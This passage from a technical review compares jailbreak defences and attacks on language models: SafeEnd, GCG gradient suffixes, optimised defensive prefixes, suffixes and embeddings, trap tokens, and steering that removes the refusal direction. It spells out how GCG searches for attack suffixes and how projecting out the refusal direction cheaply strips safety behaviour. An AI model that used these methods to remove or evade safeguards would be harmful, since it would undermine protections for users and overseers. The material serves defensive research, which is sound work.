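| After the request | 4.2% | 4.5% | 0% | 0% |

SafeEnd, which places a single refusal in the last position, worked far better than the ordinary in-context defence with ten refusals, under which the many-shot attack still succeeded 55.0% of the time on HarmBench. As the attack grew from 32 to 256 harmful examples, its success rate against SafeEnd never rose above 4.2% on Llama, 3.5% on Qwen, 2.5% on DeepSeek-V3 or 2.1% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

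This test covers a narrower range than a reader might expect from "256 examples". If the short prompts that Chen and colleagues report for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash held 32 examples each, prompts with 256 examples would have between 21,000 and 43,000 tokens, or 2% to 4% of a million-token window. On Llama, the undefended attack had already peaked at 64 examples, so the longer prompts didn't test SafeEnd against a stronger attack.

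As with Llama, the main results for Qwen may not come from attacks with 32 harmful examples. Without a defense, the attack success rate on Qwen is 39.5% in the main results, but in the separate test of attack length it starts at 22.0% with 32 examples and reaches 39.5% only at the longest length. The main results therefore seem to use each model's peak rate. The rates with SafeEnd in the main results also match its highest rates in the length test, so the comparison may still be fair. With 32 examples, however, SafeEnd would then reduce the rate on Qwen from 22.0% to at most 3.5%.

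Without any defence, the many-shot attack on HarmBench succeeded only about 10% of the time on the commercial models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which left little room for improvement. SafeEnd reduced this to 4.5% and 4.2% respectively. Attacks that develop over several turns were a much bigger threat to these models. SafeEnd reduced Crescendo's success rate on AdvBench with GPT-4o from 100% to zero.

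### Why the last position has so much effect

Chen and colleagues explain SafeEnd's success by saying that one refusal produces a large corrective shift, because safety training has taught the model to treat many different harmful requests in the same way. They add this shift to the harmful one:

Δ*Z*(*x*) ≈ Δ*Z*_harm(*x*) + Δ*Z*_safe(*x*).

The position test contradicts this account. A sum is the same in any order, but the same refusal cut the success rate by 5.5 points at the start of the prompt and by 59.3 points at the end. The equation also can't describe the activation at the request. Shen and colleagues note that models of this kind predict each token only from what precedes it. A refusal that comes after the request therefore can't change how the model processed the request and can only affect what comes later, including the reply.

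A simpler explanation is that the most recent text influences the next token most. Dai and Patel found the same tendency when they varied the order of 32 harmful and 32 harmless exchanges before a harmful request. The models complied most when the harmful exchanges came last. Moving them to the start lowered compliance by about 35 percentage points on Gemma, 19 on Llama and 13 on OLMo. Putting them in the middle had nearly the same effect, so compliance depended on whether harmful examples came shortly before the request. GPT-OSS-20B resisted in every order.

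These differences are much smaller than SafeEnd's, perhaps because harmless exchanges are weaker evidence than refusals. SafeEnd also separates the request from the reply, which none of the arrangements in Dai and Patel's experiment did. Testing a refusal placed just before the request, after all the harmful examples, would show how much of the benefit comes from recency alone, but Chen and colleagues didn't try this.

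Results from *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) suggest that interrupting the attack helps the defense. The experiment added a written reminder after each request, asking for safety, helpfulness or both. In the last row, a classifier used the model's internal activations to choose a reminder, or none, for each request.

| Text after the request | Successful jailbreaks | Refused harmless requests | Refused borderline requests |
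| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96.0% | 0% | 88.7% |
| Helpfulness reminder | 68.2% | 0% | 60.0% |
| Reminder of both | 45.7% | 0.1% | 76.7% |
| Safety reminder | 30.5% | 2.9% | 85.2% |
| Chosen for each request | 35.2% | 0.1% | 55.7% |

A reminder to be helpful stopped more than a quarter of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have worked, even though nothing in it favours refusal. The safety reminder stopped many more, so the content matters too. Even with no reminder, the model refused most borderline requests, which are harmless but look suspicious, so the safety reminder could not make over-refusal on them much worse. Choosing the reminder for each request gave slightly less protection but caused far fewer false refusals. Unlike SafeEnd, this method needs access to the model's activations.

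### Whether the model still answers the request

With SafeEnd, the last question before the reply is the one about security checks, which the assistant has already declined to answer. A low attack success rate could therefore mean that the model is responding to the added exchange and ignoring the user, because the safety classifier would count such a reply as a successful defence.

Results on ordinary tasks largely rule out the possibility that SafeEnd makes a model ignore the user when the request is harmless. With SafeEnd, Llama's score on school mathematics problems fell only from 78.1% to 77.8%, and its score on a set of questions about long documents fell from 28.4 to 28.0. A model that ignored the user would have failed these tests. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on Llama and from 19.3% to 19.7% on Qwen. On a second set of harmless questions, Qwen's rate doubled, but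 only from 1.6% to 3.2%. A defence called MUSE, which fine-tunes the model against attacks over several turns, raised Llama's over-refusal on XSTest to 28.0%. SafeEnd added about 0.05 seconds per request.

None of these tests put a harmless request after a long series of example dialogues. A user might paste in a hundred customer-service exchanges and ask for the next reply in the same style, and the added refusal would then be the most recent example of how the assistant behaves. The results against multi-turn attacks are also uncertain. In the main results, these attacks have a success rate of zero against SafeEnd in all sixteen combinations of model, attack and benchmark, while the rate for the basic many-shot attack, which SafeEnd was designed for, never drops below 3.5%. The final request in a multi-turn attack often depends on the earlier conversation, so adding an unrelated exchange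 could make the model lose track of what the request refers to, without recognising any harm. Reading the replies would show whether this happened, but Chen and colleagues report only the classifier's output.

Text at the end of a long prompt doesn't always stay effective, either. The closest comparison is the sandwich defence against prompt injection, which, like SafeEnd, adds its text last. In *MINE* (2026), attacks adapted to the defences succeeded against this defence on Llama 3.1 70B 16.3% of the time with short data and 39.8% with long data. *LongPIBench* found that defences meant to prevent injections made little difference on long documents, where most attacks succeeded nearly every time. A planted instruction differs from a series of harmful examples, but these results are a reason to test SafeEnd on prompts that fill most of a large context window.

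Chen and colleagues didn't test SafeEnd against an attacker who knew about it, and they list more adaptive attackers as future work. The added exchange is the same in every prompt and its full text is in the paper, so an attacker could design a request around it. The provider still has the advantage of adding its text last, but only on its own servers. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the refusal out.

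## Optimised prompts that break or protect a model

People write example dialogues and warnings by guessing which wording will work. A program with access to a model's gradients can search for the wording instead. The same search can produce text that makes a model comply or text that makes it refuse, and the result usually looks like gibberish.

### Searching for tokens with gradients

The best-known search algorithm is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the 2023 paper that also introduced AdvBench. The attacker adds a short suffix to a harmful request and chooses a target, which is the opening of a reply that agrees to help. The search tries to reduce the target's negative log-likelihood, or loss,

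L(*x*, *a*) = −ln *p*(target | *x*, *a*),

where *x* is the request and *a* the suffix. The target covers only the opening because a request has many possible answers, and a model that has begun to agree usually continues.

Gradients show how to adjust a number slightly, but tokens are discrete fragments of text, so GCG uses the gradient only to estimate which replacement tokens at each position in the suffix would lower the loss most. It then runs the model on a random sample of these replacements, keeps the best one and repeats. An older algorithm, AutoPrompt, considered only one position at each step. With the same number of trials per step, GCG made the chat model Vicuna produce an exact target text 88% of the time, against 25% for AutoPrompt. Minimising the total loss across several requests and models gives one suffix that works on many of them.

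A defender can run this search with a refusal as the target, without changing anything else in the algorithm. In the notation used earlier, the attacker runs F(comply) and the defender runs F(refuse).

### The contest as a minimax problem

The defender also has to anticipate how an attacker will adapt to the protective text. Let *d* be the defender's tokens and L_refuse the negative log-likelihood of a refusal. The defender's problem is

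min over *d* of [max over *a* of L_refuse(*x*, *a*, *d*)].

Choosing *d* is a minimax problem. The attacker sees *d* and chooses the *a* that makes a refusal least likely, so the defender chooses the *d* that makes a refusal most likely against the attacker's best *a*.

Suppose there are two defensive texts and two attacks. The first text has a loss of 0.1 against the first attack and 3 against the second, while the second text has losses of 0.5 and 0.7. Against the first attack alone, the first text is better, with a refusal probability of 90% rather than 61%. But an attacker who can choose would use the second attack, which gives refusal probabilities of 5% for the first text and 50% for the second, so the second text is the minimax choice.

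In practice, researchers let the attacker minimise the loss of a compliant reply and let the defender minimise the loss of a refusal under that attack:

*a*\*(*d*) = argmin over *a* of L_comply(*x*, *a*, *d*)

*d*\* = argmin over *d* of L_refuse(*x*, *a*\*(*d*), *d*).

This is slightly different from the minimax problem, because a model can also produce a reply that neither complies nor refuses.

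Nobody can solve the attacker's optimisation problem exactly. *Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens allows over 10¹⁰⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens. A practical search finds a good attack but probably not the best one, so the measured worst case makes the defence look stronger than it is.

### Robust Prompt Optimization

In *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, Zhou, Li and Wang (2024) approximated the attacker with three kinds of jailbreak: a handwritten collection, GCG, and PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request. They optimised a 20-token defensive suffix on Llama 2 7B using 25 harmful requests. Every 50 steps, they generated new GCG and PAIR attacks against the current suffix and selected the jailbreak most likely to make the model comply. Between these updates,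 they changed the suffix to make refusals more likely. The search ran for 500 steps, so the simulated attacker could respond only about ten times.

The developer places the finished suffix after the user's text. The table shows attack success rates without and with it.

| Model | PAIR on JailbreakBench | Average of six attacks on HarmBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna (13B) | 82% → 16% | 48.0% → 29.6% |
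| Llama 2 (7B) | 4% → 0% | 9.7% → 3.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% → 6% | 27.2% → 18.5% |
| GPT-4 | 50% → 6% | 19.2% → 15.7% |

The suffix worked on OpenAI's closed models although the researchers had optimised it on Llama 2. The gains were smaller on HarmBench, partly because it includes four attacks that the researchers did not use in the optimisation. But they did use PAIR, and its success rate against GPT-4 on HarmBench fell only from 33.8% to 31.2%. The two benchmarks use different requests and judges, so it is hard to tell which result better represents the defence.

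The suffix also did little against handwritten jailbreaks on Vicuna, lowering their success rate from 79% to 70%. A few example refusals in the prompt lowered it to 41%.

In an adaptive test, the attacker optimised against the finished defensive suffix. On Vicuna, PAIR's success rate rose only from 16% to 20%, and GCG's reached 1%. Both stayed at zero on Llama 2. These attacks used the same algorithms as the simulated attacker. Nasr and colleagues later broke the defence 96% of the time with a gradient attack.

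Zhou and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee for new requests and attackers, but it appears to contain an error. The term for the probability that a new attacker is stronger has a plus sign, so the guaranteed protection increases as stronger attackers become more likely, even though they write in explaining the formula that protection may weaken.

Finding the defensive suffix took a few hours and about an eighth of the computation needed to find a GCG attack suffix. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's existing tendency to refuse harmful requests, which the defender only has to strengthen.

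### Prompt Adversarial Tuning

Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, optimised a 15-token prefix, which the developer puts before the user's text. Their algorithm updates the attack and the defence in turn for 100 rounds. Each update of the attack makes compliance likelier, and each update of the prefix reduces

*α*L_useful + (1 − *α*)L_refuse.

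L_useful is the loss for normal answers to harmless questions, which the researchers took from a collection of real Bing queries. This term stops the search from settling on a prefix that makes the model refuse everything. A larger *α* preserves more usefulness but gives less protection.

Mo and colleagues consider it too demanding to expect robustness against an attacker who knows everything, so their main tests assume that the prefix and the model's weights are secret. They drop this assumption in an adaptive test. The table shows success rates on Vicuna 7B for the automated attacks GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN (which searches for readable attack text) and TAP (which explores several rewordings of a request at once).

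| Attack | No defence | Secret prefix | Known prefix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | 92% | 1% | 23% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 5% | 37% |
| PAIR | 79% | 1% | 21% |
| TAP | 55% | 2% | 18% |

On Llama 2, attacks succeeded 0% to 2% of the time when the prefix was secret and 9% to 15% of the time when the attacker knew it. The defence still helps when the attacker knows the prefix, but much less.

The results for PAIR and TAP are puzzling, because these attacks only need the model's replies and shouldn't benefit from knowing the prefix. A likely explanation is that the researchers prepared the attacks in the "secret" column on the unprotected model. If so, an attacker could reach the higher rates on a live service just by querying the protected model. The prefix may also be hard to keep secret, since Zhou and colleagues found that models sometimes mention the defensive text in their replies.

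To protect closed models, Mo and colleagues optimised a prefix on two versions of Vicuna. Averaged over five attacks, it reduced the success rate from 42.2% to 2.6% on GPT-3.5 and from 15.2% to 0.8% on GPT-4. The largest drop, from 92% to 4%, was for GCG on GPT-3.5. The attack suffixes in that test came from the same two versions of Vicuna, so part of the drop may come from changing the prompt. A written safety reminder reduced the same rate to 10%, but it did more damage to usefulness. GPT-3.5's score on a conversation test fell from 8.39 out of 10 to 5.57 with the reminder and to 8.06 with the optimised prefix.

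A later comparison by other researchers was less favourable to both defences. In *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested them on five open-weight models and averaged the results over plain harmful requests and eight types of jailbreak.

| Model | No defence | Prompt Adversarial Tuning | Robust Prompt Optimization |
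| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 6.8% | 5.7% | 2.6% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 9.6% | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Vicuna (13B) | 35.4% | 21.3% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek (7B) | 59.5% | 62.1% | 58.0% |
| OpenChat (7B) | 71.2% | 69.3% | 71.4% |

Neither defence made much difference on DeepSeek or OpenChat, the two most vulnerable models. This fits Zhou and colleagues' explanation, because a text that strengthens existing refusals can't do much for a model that rarely refuses.

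Robust Prompt Optimization appears to protect Vicuna very well, but the protected model answered only 11.8% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, down from 90.9%. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 54.7% to 26.0%, about the same as guessing among four options. Zhou and colleagues had measured a fall of only one percentage point on the same model, so the two implementations must differ. Obidov and colleagues were also promoting a rival defence, which gave them less reason to get the best results from older ones.

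### Optimising embeddings instead of words

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The vocabulary has a fixed set of embeddings, but the model can process any list of the right length. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, optimised five such lists directly and left the model's weights unchanged. On Llama 3 8B, each list contains 4,096 numbers, so the method adjusts about 20,000 numbers in total.

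Optimising embeddings gives the defender more freedom than choosing words. The optimiser can move every number in an embedding slightly in the direction the gradient indicates, without guessing and testing replacement tokens. It can also reach values that no word has. On Llama 3.1, the optimised embeddings were about a hundred times as large as those in the vocabulary, measured by the sum of their absolute values.

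Half of the training examples contained a prompt injection and half were clean. In both cases, the correct response was the one the undefended model gave to the clean version. The method protects only against injections, not jailbreaks.

Only the provider of a closed model can create these embeddings, because the optimisation requires gradients. The provider adds them to the vocabulary as special tokens, and each application's developer decides whether to switch them on. A user or a hostile web page can supply only text, and no ordinary words produce embeddings of this size. The defender loses this advantage when the attacker runs an open-weight model. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) describes an attack that changes the embeddings of the request itself.

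Chen and colleagues compared DefensiveTokens with the fine-tuned defences StruQ and SecAlign. The version of SecAlign in the table trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The first two columns of results give attack success rates on Llama 3 8B for 208 tasks from the AlpacaFarm benchmark, and the third covers an agent that uses tools. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of a GPT-4 model without an attack.

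| Defence | Prewritten attacks | Gradient attack | Agent | Preferred answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51.4% | 94.7% | 29.6% | 26.5% |
| Sandwich | 56.7% | 100% | 14.8% | 26.8% |
| DefensiveTokens | 0.5% | 37.5% | 2.7% | 27.0% |
| StruQ, all weights | 0% | 2.9% | 0% | 27.9% |
| SecAlign, add-on | 0% | 1.9% | 0% | 27.0% |

Five embeddings work almost as well as fine-tuning against prewritten attacks but much less well against a gradient attack. The attacker in the gradient test knew the embeddings, so the remaining protection doesn't depend on keeping them secret. Fine-tuning can adjust far more parameters, which may explain its advantage.

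However, fine-tuning performs unusually well on Llama 3. Averaged over four models, the gradient attack succeeded 48.8% of the time against DefensiveTokens and 28.8% against StruQ with all weights trained. On Falcon3 7B, it succeeded 59.4% of the time against DefensiveTokens and 81.7% against SecAlign. The fine-tuned defences have also failed against stronger attackers. Nasr and colleagues broke StruQ in every case they tried.

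The position of the embeddings mainly affects how useful the model's answers are. On Llama 3.1, five embeddings at the start of the input cut the success rate of prewritten attacks from 69.2% to 0.5%, and the judge still preferred the model's answers 28.5% of the time. At the end, they cut the success rate to zero, but the judge preferred only 5.1% of the answers. Attention may explain the difference. Later tokens attend to earlier ones, so embeddings at the start can influence how the model processes the whole input, while those at the end, like SafeEnd's refusal, can affect only the reply. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but reverse the direction, saying that embeddings at the start can attend to everything that follows. Very large embeddings immediately before the reply may also drown out the request.

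Obidov and colleagues' rival defence calculates a new embedding for each request. A small network takes the model's activations at a middle layer as input and produces the embedding, a list of numbers that is inserted at that layer for the remaining layers to use. Average attack success fell below 1.5% on all five models, which still answered at least 93% of harmless requests that looked suspicious. When the researchers used one fixed embedding at the same layer, attacks on OpenChat succeeded 79.3% of the time, compared with 1.0% when the embedding depended on the request. This suggests that a single fixed text or embedding is a poor defence for models that seldom refuse. However, the researchers describe no test in which an attacker optimised against the new defence.

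### Leading the attacker's search astray

*Snare* tries to make the attacker's search fail by changing the gradients that guide it. Du and colleagues choose 100 "trap tokens", which are rare in ordinary text, and fine-tune a small add-on to the model so that these tokens look useful to an attacker. For each random suffix *S*, they make a copy *S*′ with one token replaced by a trap token. If L is the loss for a harmful reply, two of the training goals together require

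*η* ≤ L(*S*′) ≤ L(*S*) − *γ*.

The right-hand inequality makes the trap look like progress to the attacker, because adding it lowers the attacker's loss by at least *γ*. The left-hand inequality keeps the loss above a floor *η*, so the harmful reply remains unlikely. A third goal is for the gradient to rank trap tokens above other replacements. A fourth is for the model to respond to a trap with a harmless reply that isn't a refusal, so that an attacker who counts every non-refusal as a success stops too early. In *Snare*, the attacker changes the prompt and the defender changes the weights, so it is not a shared mechanism in the strict sense. *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (2020) had already used traps to detect similar attacks on text classifiers.

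In tests with five attacks on three open-weight models, *Snare* reduced the average success rate from 53% to 1%. The 1% figure excludes successful attacks with enough trap tokens for the provider to identify them. Including those, 124 of 1,500 attempts (8.3%) succeeded, and the provider could trace 109 of them by their trap tokens. All 91 successes from one attack were traceable, but only 18 of the 33 from the other four were. Tracing protects people only if the provider checks the prompt before sending the reply.

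False successes were common with AutoDAN, which counts any reply without a refusal as a success. On Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, all of its apparent successes against *Snare* were harmless replies. *Snare* also gave some protection against attacks that don't use a suffix, even though trap tokens can't expose them. PAIR's success rate fell from 17% to 6%.

Du and colleagues then told the attacker which tokens were traps. An attacker who avoided all of them left almost no trace but still never succeeded, even with up to 4,000 steps. This is encouraging, but the test used only GCG on Qwen 2.5, where GCG had succeeded only 28% of the time without a defence. Another of their five attacks, which had succeeded 94% of the time on the same model, would have been a harder test. The defence lowered Vicuna's general knowledge score from 54.6% to 50.4%, while the other two models' scores changed by less than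 two points.

### What each side needs

An attacker needs white-box access to run GCG. According to Nasr and colleagues, a standard run takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for a suffix of 20 tokens. They consider gradient attacks on text unreliable because small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects. But the algorithms are improving. In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025), Xiu, Yang and colleagues report success on all 40 open-weight models tested, after an average of about 137 iterations. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents developed attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

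The provider can optimise its text before releasing the model. Optimising DefensiveTokens took an hour on four graphics processors. But the provider has to protect against many attacks with the same text, whereas an attacker can optimise a new suffix for each request. Some defences depend more on secrecy than others. Prompt Adversarial Tuning lost much of its effect when the attacker knew the prefix, while *Snare* still resisted GCG when the attacker knew every trap.

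An attacker without the target's weights can optimise a suffix on an open-weight model and hope it transfers. This worked well at first. In 2023, GCG suffixes optimised on small open-weight models succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% of the time against Claude. The success against OpenAI's models may have been partly because one of the source models, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT's replies.

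Transfer to newer commercial models has been much poorer. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) optimised injections on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models. The injections worked roughly a quarter to a third of the time on other Qwen models but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The highest rate outside the Qwen family was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

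Defensive text has transferred between models better than attack suffixes in published tests. A prefix that Mo and colleagues optimised on Llama 3 reduced GCG's success on Vicuna from 92% to 2%, and text optimised on open-weight models also protected GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This is probably because safety-trained models already share a tendency to refuse, while an attack suffix has to exploit weaknesses that may be specific to one model. However, these defences were tested on models from 2023 and 2024, mostly against attacks that weren't adapted to them, so the results aren't directly comparable with those of attacks on newer models. Optimised embeddings depend on one model's internal representations, so the provider has to recalculate them for each new model.

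The direction of transfer may also matter. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that suffixes from Llama 3.2, which had stronger safety training than Qwen, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. If this holds generally, attackers will find it hard to transfer suffixes from weakly protected open-weight models to well-protected commercial ones.

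## Steering vectors that remove or strengthen refusal

The embeddings that Chen and colleagues optimised enter a model along with the prompt. Anyone who can run the model's weights can also change its calculations between the prompt and the reply. Researchers call this activation steering, and it needs little computing power.

### How a steering vector works

Activations are the numbers that a model calculates while it processes a text. Each token has a running list of them, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Every layer reads the list and adds to it, first from attention and then from a small neural network:

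*x*(after the layer) = *x*(before the layer) + attention output + network output.

In Llama 3 8B, the list marks a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Many behaviours correspond roughly to a direction in this space.

To find such a direction, researchers run the model on two sets of prompts that differ mainly in the behaviour of interest. They record the activations at one layer, average each set and subtract one average from the other:

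*v* = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it).

Averaging cancels most of what is specific to individual prompts. A popular version of this method, contrastive activation addition, uses pairs of multiple-choice questions that are identical except for the letter of the chosen answer.

The result, *v*, is a steering vector. While the model runs, the software adds it to the residual stream:

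*h*′ = *h* + *mv*.

The sign of the multiplier *m* sets the direction and its size sets the strength, as in West and Aydin's example of political slant. A long series of harmful examples can also shift a request's activations, but a steering vector does so without using any of the context window.

Attackers and defenders can use the same steering software. In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) treat steering as a control problem, like keeping a room at a set temperature. Ordinary steering corrects in proportion to the current error, which can leave some error in place. They add corrections for persistent error and for overshooting. They tested the method for jailbreaking models and for making model output less toxic.

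### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied the mean-difference method to refusal. They studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. In each model they found one vector that controlled refusal. Removing it made the models answer most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

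An example with two dimensions instead of thousands shows the possible operations. Suppose the average activation is (2, 1) for harmless requests and (5, 5) for harmful ones. The refusal vector is the difference, *r* = (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the refusal direction, *r̂* = (0.6, 0.8). The amount of refusal in any activation *x* is its component along this direction, *x* · *r̂*, which is 2 for the harmless average and 7 for the harmful one.

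- **Addition** moves the harmless request to (2, 1) + (3, 4) = (5, 5), where the model would refuse it.
- **Subtraction** moves the harmful request to (5, 5) − (3, 4) = (2, 1), where the model would answer it. But a more extreme request at (8, 9) only moves to (5, 5), so the model would still refuse.
- **Projection** removes the whole component, however large it is: *x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *r̂*)*r̂*. All three requests end up at (0.8, −0.6), and the model can no longer tell them apart by this direction.

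Adding the refusal vector back reverses subtraction but not projection, which destroys the information about how harmful each request looked. Projection also suits an attacker better than addition suits a defender. An attacker can apply projection to every request, because there is little refusal to remove from harmless ones. A defender who adds the vector to every request makes the model refuse harmless ones too, so the defender needs a way to tell which requests to steer.

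Arditi and colleagues used projection for their attack and tested it on HarmBench. It succeeded 78% to 84% of the time on three Qwen models. On three Llama 2 models, it succeeded 61% to 80% of the time without the developer's default system prompt, but only 4% to 23% with it. The prompt contains safety instructions, but it gives little protection against this attack because anyone who can edit a model's activations can also leave out the prompt.

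The attack did little other damage. For the largest model in each of five families, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because its questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes resemble requests that models refuse. The attacker needs no examples of harmful answers, and the computing for a model with 70 billion parameters cost under $5.

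The refusal direction may also help explain why optimised suffixes work. In a small Qwen model, adding a GCG suffix to harmful requests reduced their refusal component to about the level of harmless ones. Attention heads that normally strengthened this component shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. A random suffix of the same length had no such effect. If this holds beyond the one suffix and model tested, some prompt attacks and activation attacks work by suppressing the same internal feature.

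### Whether one direction is enough

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later used gradients to search for further directions that control refusal. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, it found sets of up to five perpendicular directions, and any positive combination of the directions in a set also controlled refusal.

Models also refuse for different reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, of incomplete questions and of tasks the model can't do. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. On Gemma 2 9B, most pairs had a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6.

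But adding any of the 11 vectors had nearly the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, and the choice of vector mainly changed the style of the refusal. When the researchers removed the direction for harmful requests, however, the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 kinds suppressed refusal much more broadly.

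Recognising harm may also be separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026) describes an experiment that found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a refusal direction in the chat markers that follow it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal direction while the model still represented the request as harmful. A defence could therefore use the harmfulness direction to detect attacks that have weakened the refusal direction.

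An attacker may not need to remove several refusal directions. According to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), researchers still disagree about whether removing several works better than removing one, and the newest open-weight models are not uniformly harder to strip of refusal than their predecessors.

### Vectors that weaken refusal by accident

A developer may use steering for something unrelated to safety, such as making a model more open to new ideas. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested whether this affects refusal. They built vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness, hallucination and self-awareness, and applied them to Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5, with multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5.

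The test used the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, first on their own and then with two simple jailbreaks. Prefix injection tells the model to begin its reply with a given sentence, and refusal suppression forbids the usual wording of a refusal. GPT-4o mini judged the replies.

Steering changed the attack success rate in every model. The largest increase was 57 percentage points, and the largest decrease was 50. The effect was usually less than 15 points without a jailbreak but often more than 30 with one. Reversing the sign of a vector roughly reversed its effect.

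A trait's meaning poorly predicted its vector's effect. The vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made attacks more successful, as one might expect of a more agreeable model. But the vectors for opposing LGBTQ rights and for coordinating with other AI systems made the models refuse more.

Li and colleagues found a better predictor in each vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction. For each vector they calculated how fast the success rate changed with the multiplier:

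slope = [ASR(*m* = 1.5) − ASR(*m* = −1.5)] / 3.

They then fitted a straight line for each model,

slope = *γ*₀ + *γ*₁ × (cosine similarity),

in which a negative *γ*₁ means that vectors pointing towards refusal make attacks less successful. The table gives *γ*₁ for each setting, followed in brackets by R², the share of the variation between vectors that the line accounts for.

| Model | No jailbreak | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression |
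| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 (7B) | −18 (0.90) | −37 (0.87) | −54 (0.94) |
| Gemma (7B) | −52 (0.85) | −82 (0.87) | −39 (0.64) |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B) | −22 (0.66) | 1 (0.02) | −32 (0.88) |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | −27 (0.92) | −125 (0.85) | −66 (0.88) |
| Qwen 2.5 (14B) | −20 (0.61) | −181 (0.91) | −154 (0.98) |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | −29 (0.84) | −193 (0.88) | −242 (0.91) |

The coefficient of −193 is the change in slope when similarity rises by 1, which is far more than these vectors differ. If two vectors' similarities to the refusal direction differ by 0.1, the slope of the one closer to refusal will be about 19 points lower. Moving the multiplier from 0 to 1 would then leave the attack success rate about 19 points lower with that vector than with the other.

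Under prefix injection, the relationship is strong in five of the six models (R² of at least 0.85), although each line is fitted to only nine vectors. The smallest Qwen model shows no relationship under prefix injection but a clear one under refusal suppression.

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to steering. Only the Qwen models allow a clean comparison by size, because the three models with 7 billion parameters differ widely from one another. Within the Qwen family, the coefficient grows with size under both jailbreaks but hardly changes without one. Part of this growth could come from differences in the vectors' lengths. The researchers used the raw mean differences, and cosine similarity ignores length, so the same multiplier may steer one model more strongly than another.

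They also tried to repair the vectors by removing the refusal component from each one before adding it:

*v*⊥ = *v* − (*v* · *r̂*)*r̂*.

Removing the refusal component reduced the average change in attack success by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. On Qwen 14B under prefix injection, the average change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. This is evidence that the refusal component causes some of the effect, but most of it remained.

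The researchers offer two possible explanations for why the similarity predicts the damage so well while removing the corresponding component repairs so little of it. Refusal may depend on further directions that the repair didn't touch, or later layers may rebuild the missing component. The similarity could also be partly a marker for something else that the harmful vectors have in common.

Among the vectors that made models safer, the one for opposing LGBTQ rights sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, while the one for self-awareness reduced them. Li and colleagues report that general ability was nearly unaffected, but their evidence for this is weak. Each of the four Qwen models got exactly the same trivia score with every vector as with none, which suggests that the steering had no effect in that test. On general knowledge, Gemma scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing, and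 Qwen 7B's score changed by up to 12 points.

### A linear gain and a quadratic loss

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, give a theory of how the cost depends on the size of the vector. They measure alignment as *B*, the probability of a good response minus the probability of a bad one, so *B* runs from −1 to 1. With a steering vector of size *r*,

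*B* ≥ tanh(*kr* + arctanh *B*₀),

where *B*₀ is the value without steering and *k* measures how cleanly the vector separates good responses from bad ones. Put another way, each unit of steering adds at least 2*k* to the log-odds of a good response. In the earlier derivation for example dialogues, each refusal in the prompt also added a fixed amount to these odds.

Helpfulness is the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. If this probability is *P*₀ without steering, the tightest form of their bound is

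*P*(correct) ≤ *P*₀ / [*P*₀ + (1 − *P*₀)(1 + *cr*²)],

where *c* depends on how much the vector disturbs unrelated answers. The square comes from the assumption that the vector acts as random noise on such questions. For small vectors, the gain in alignment is proportional to *r* and the loss of helpfulness to *r*², so a little steering is cheap.

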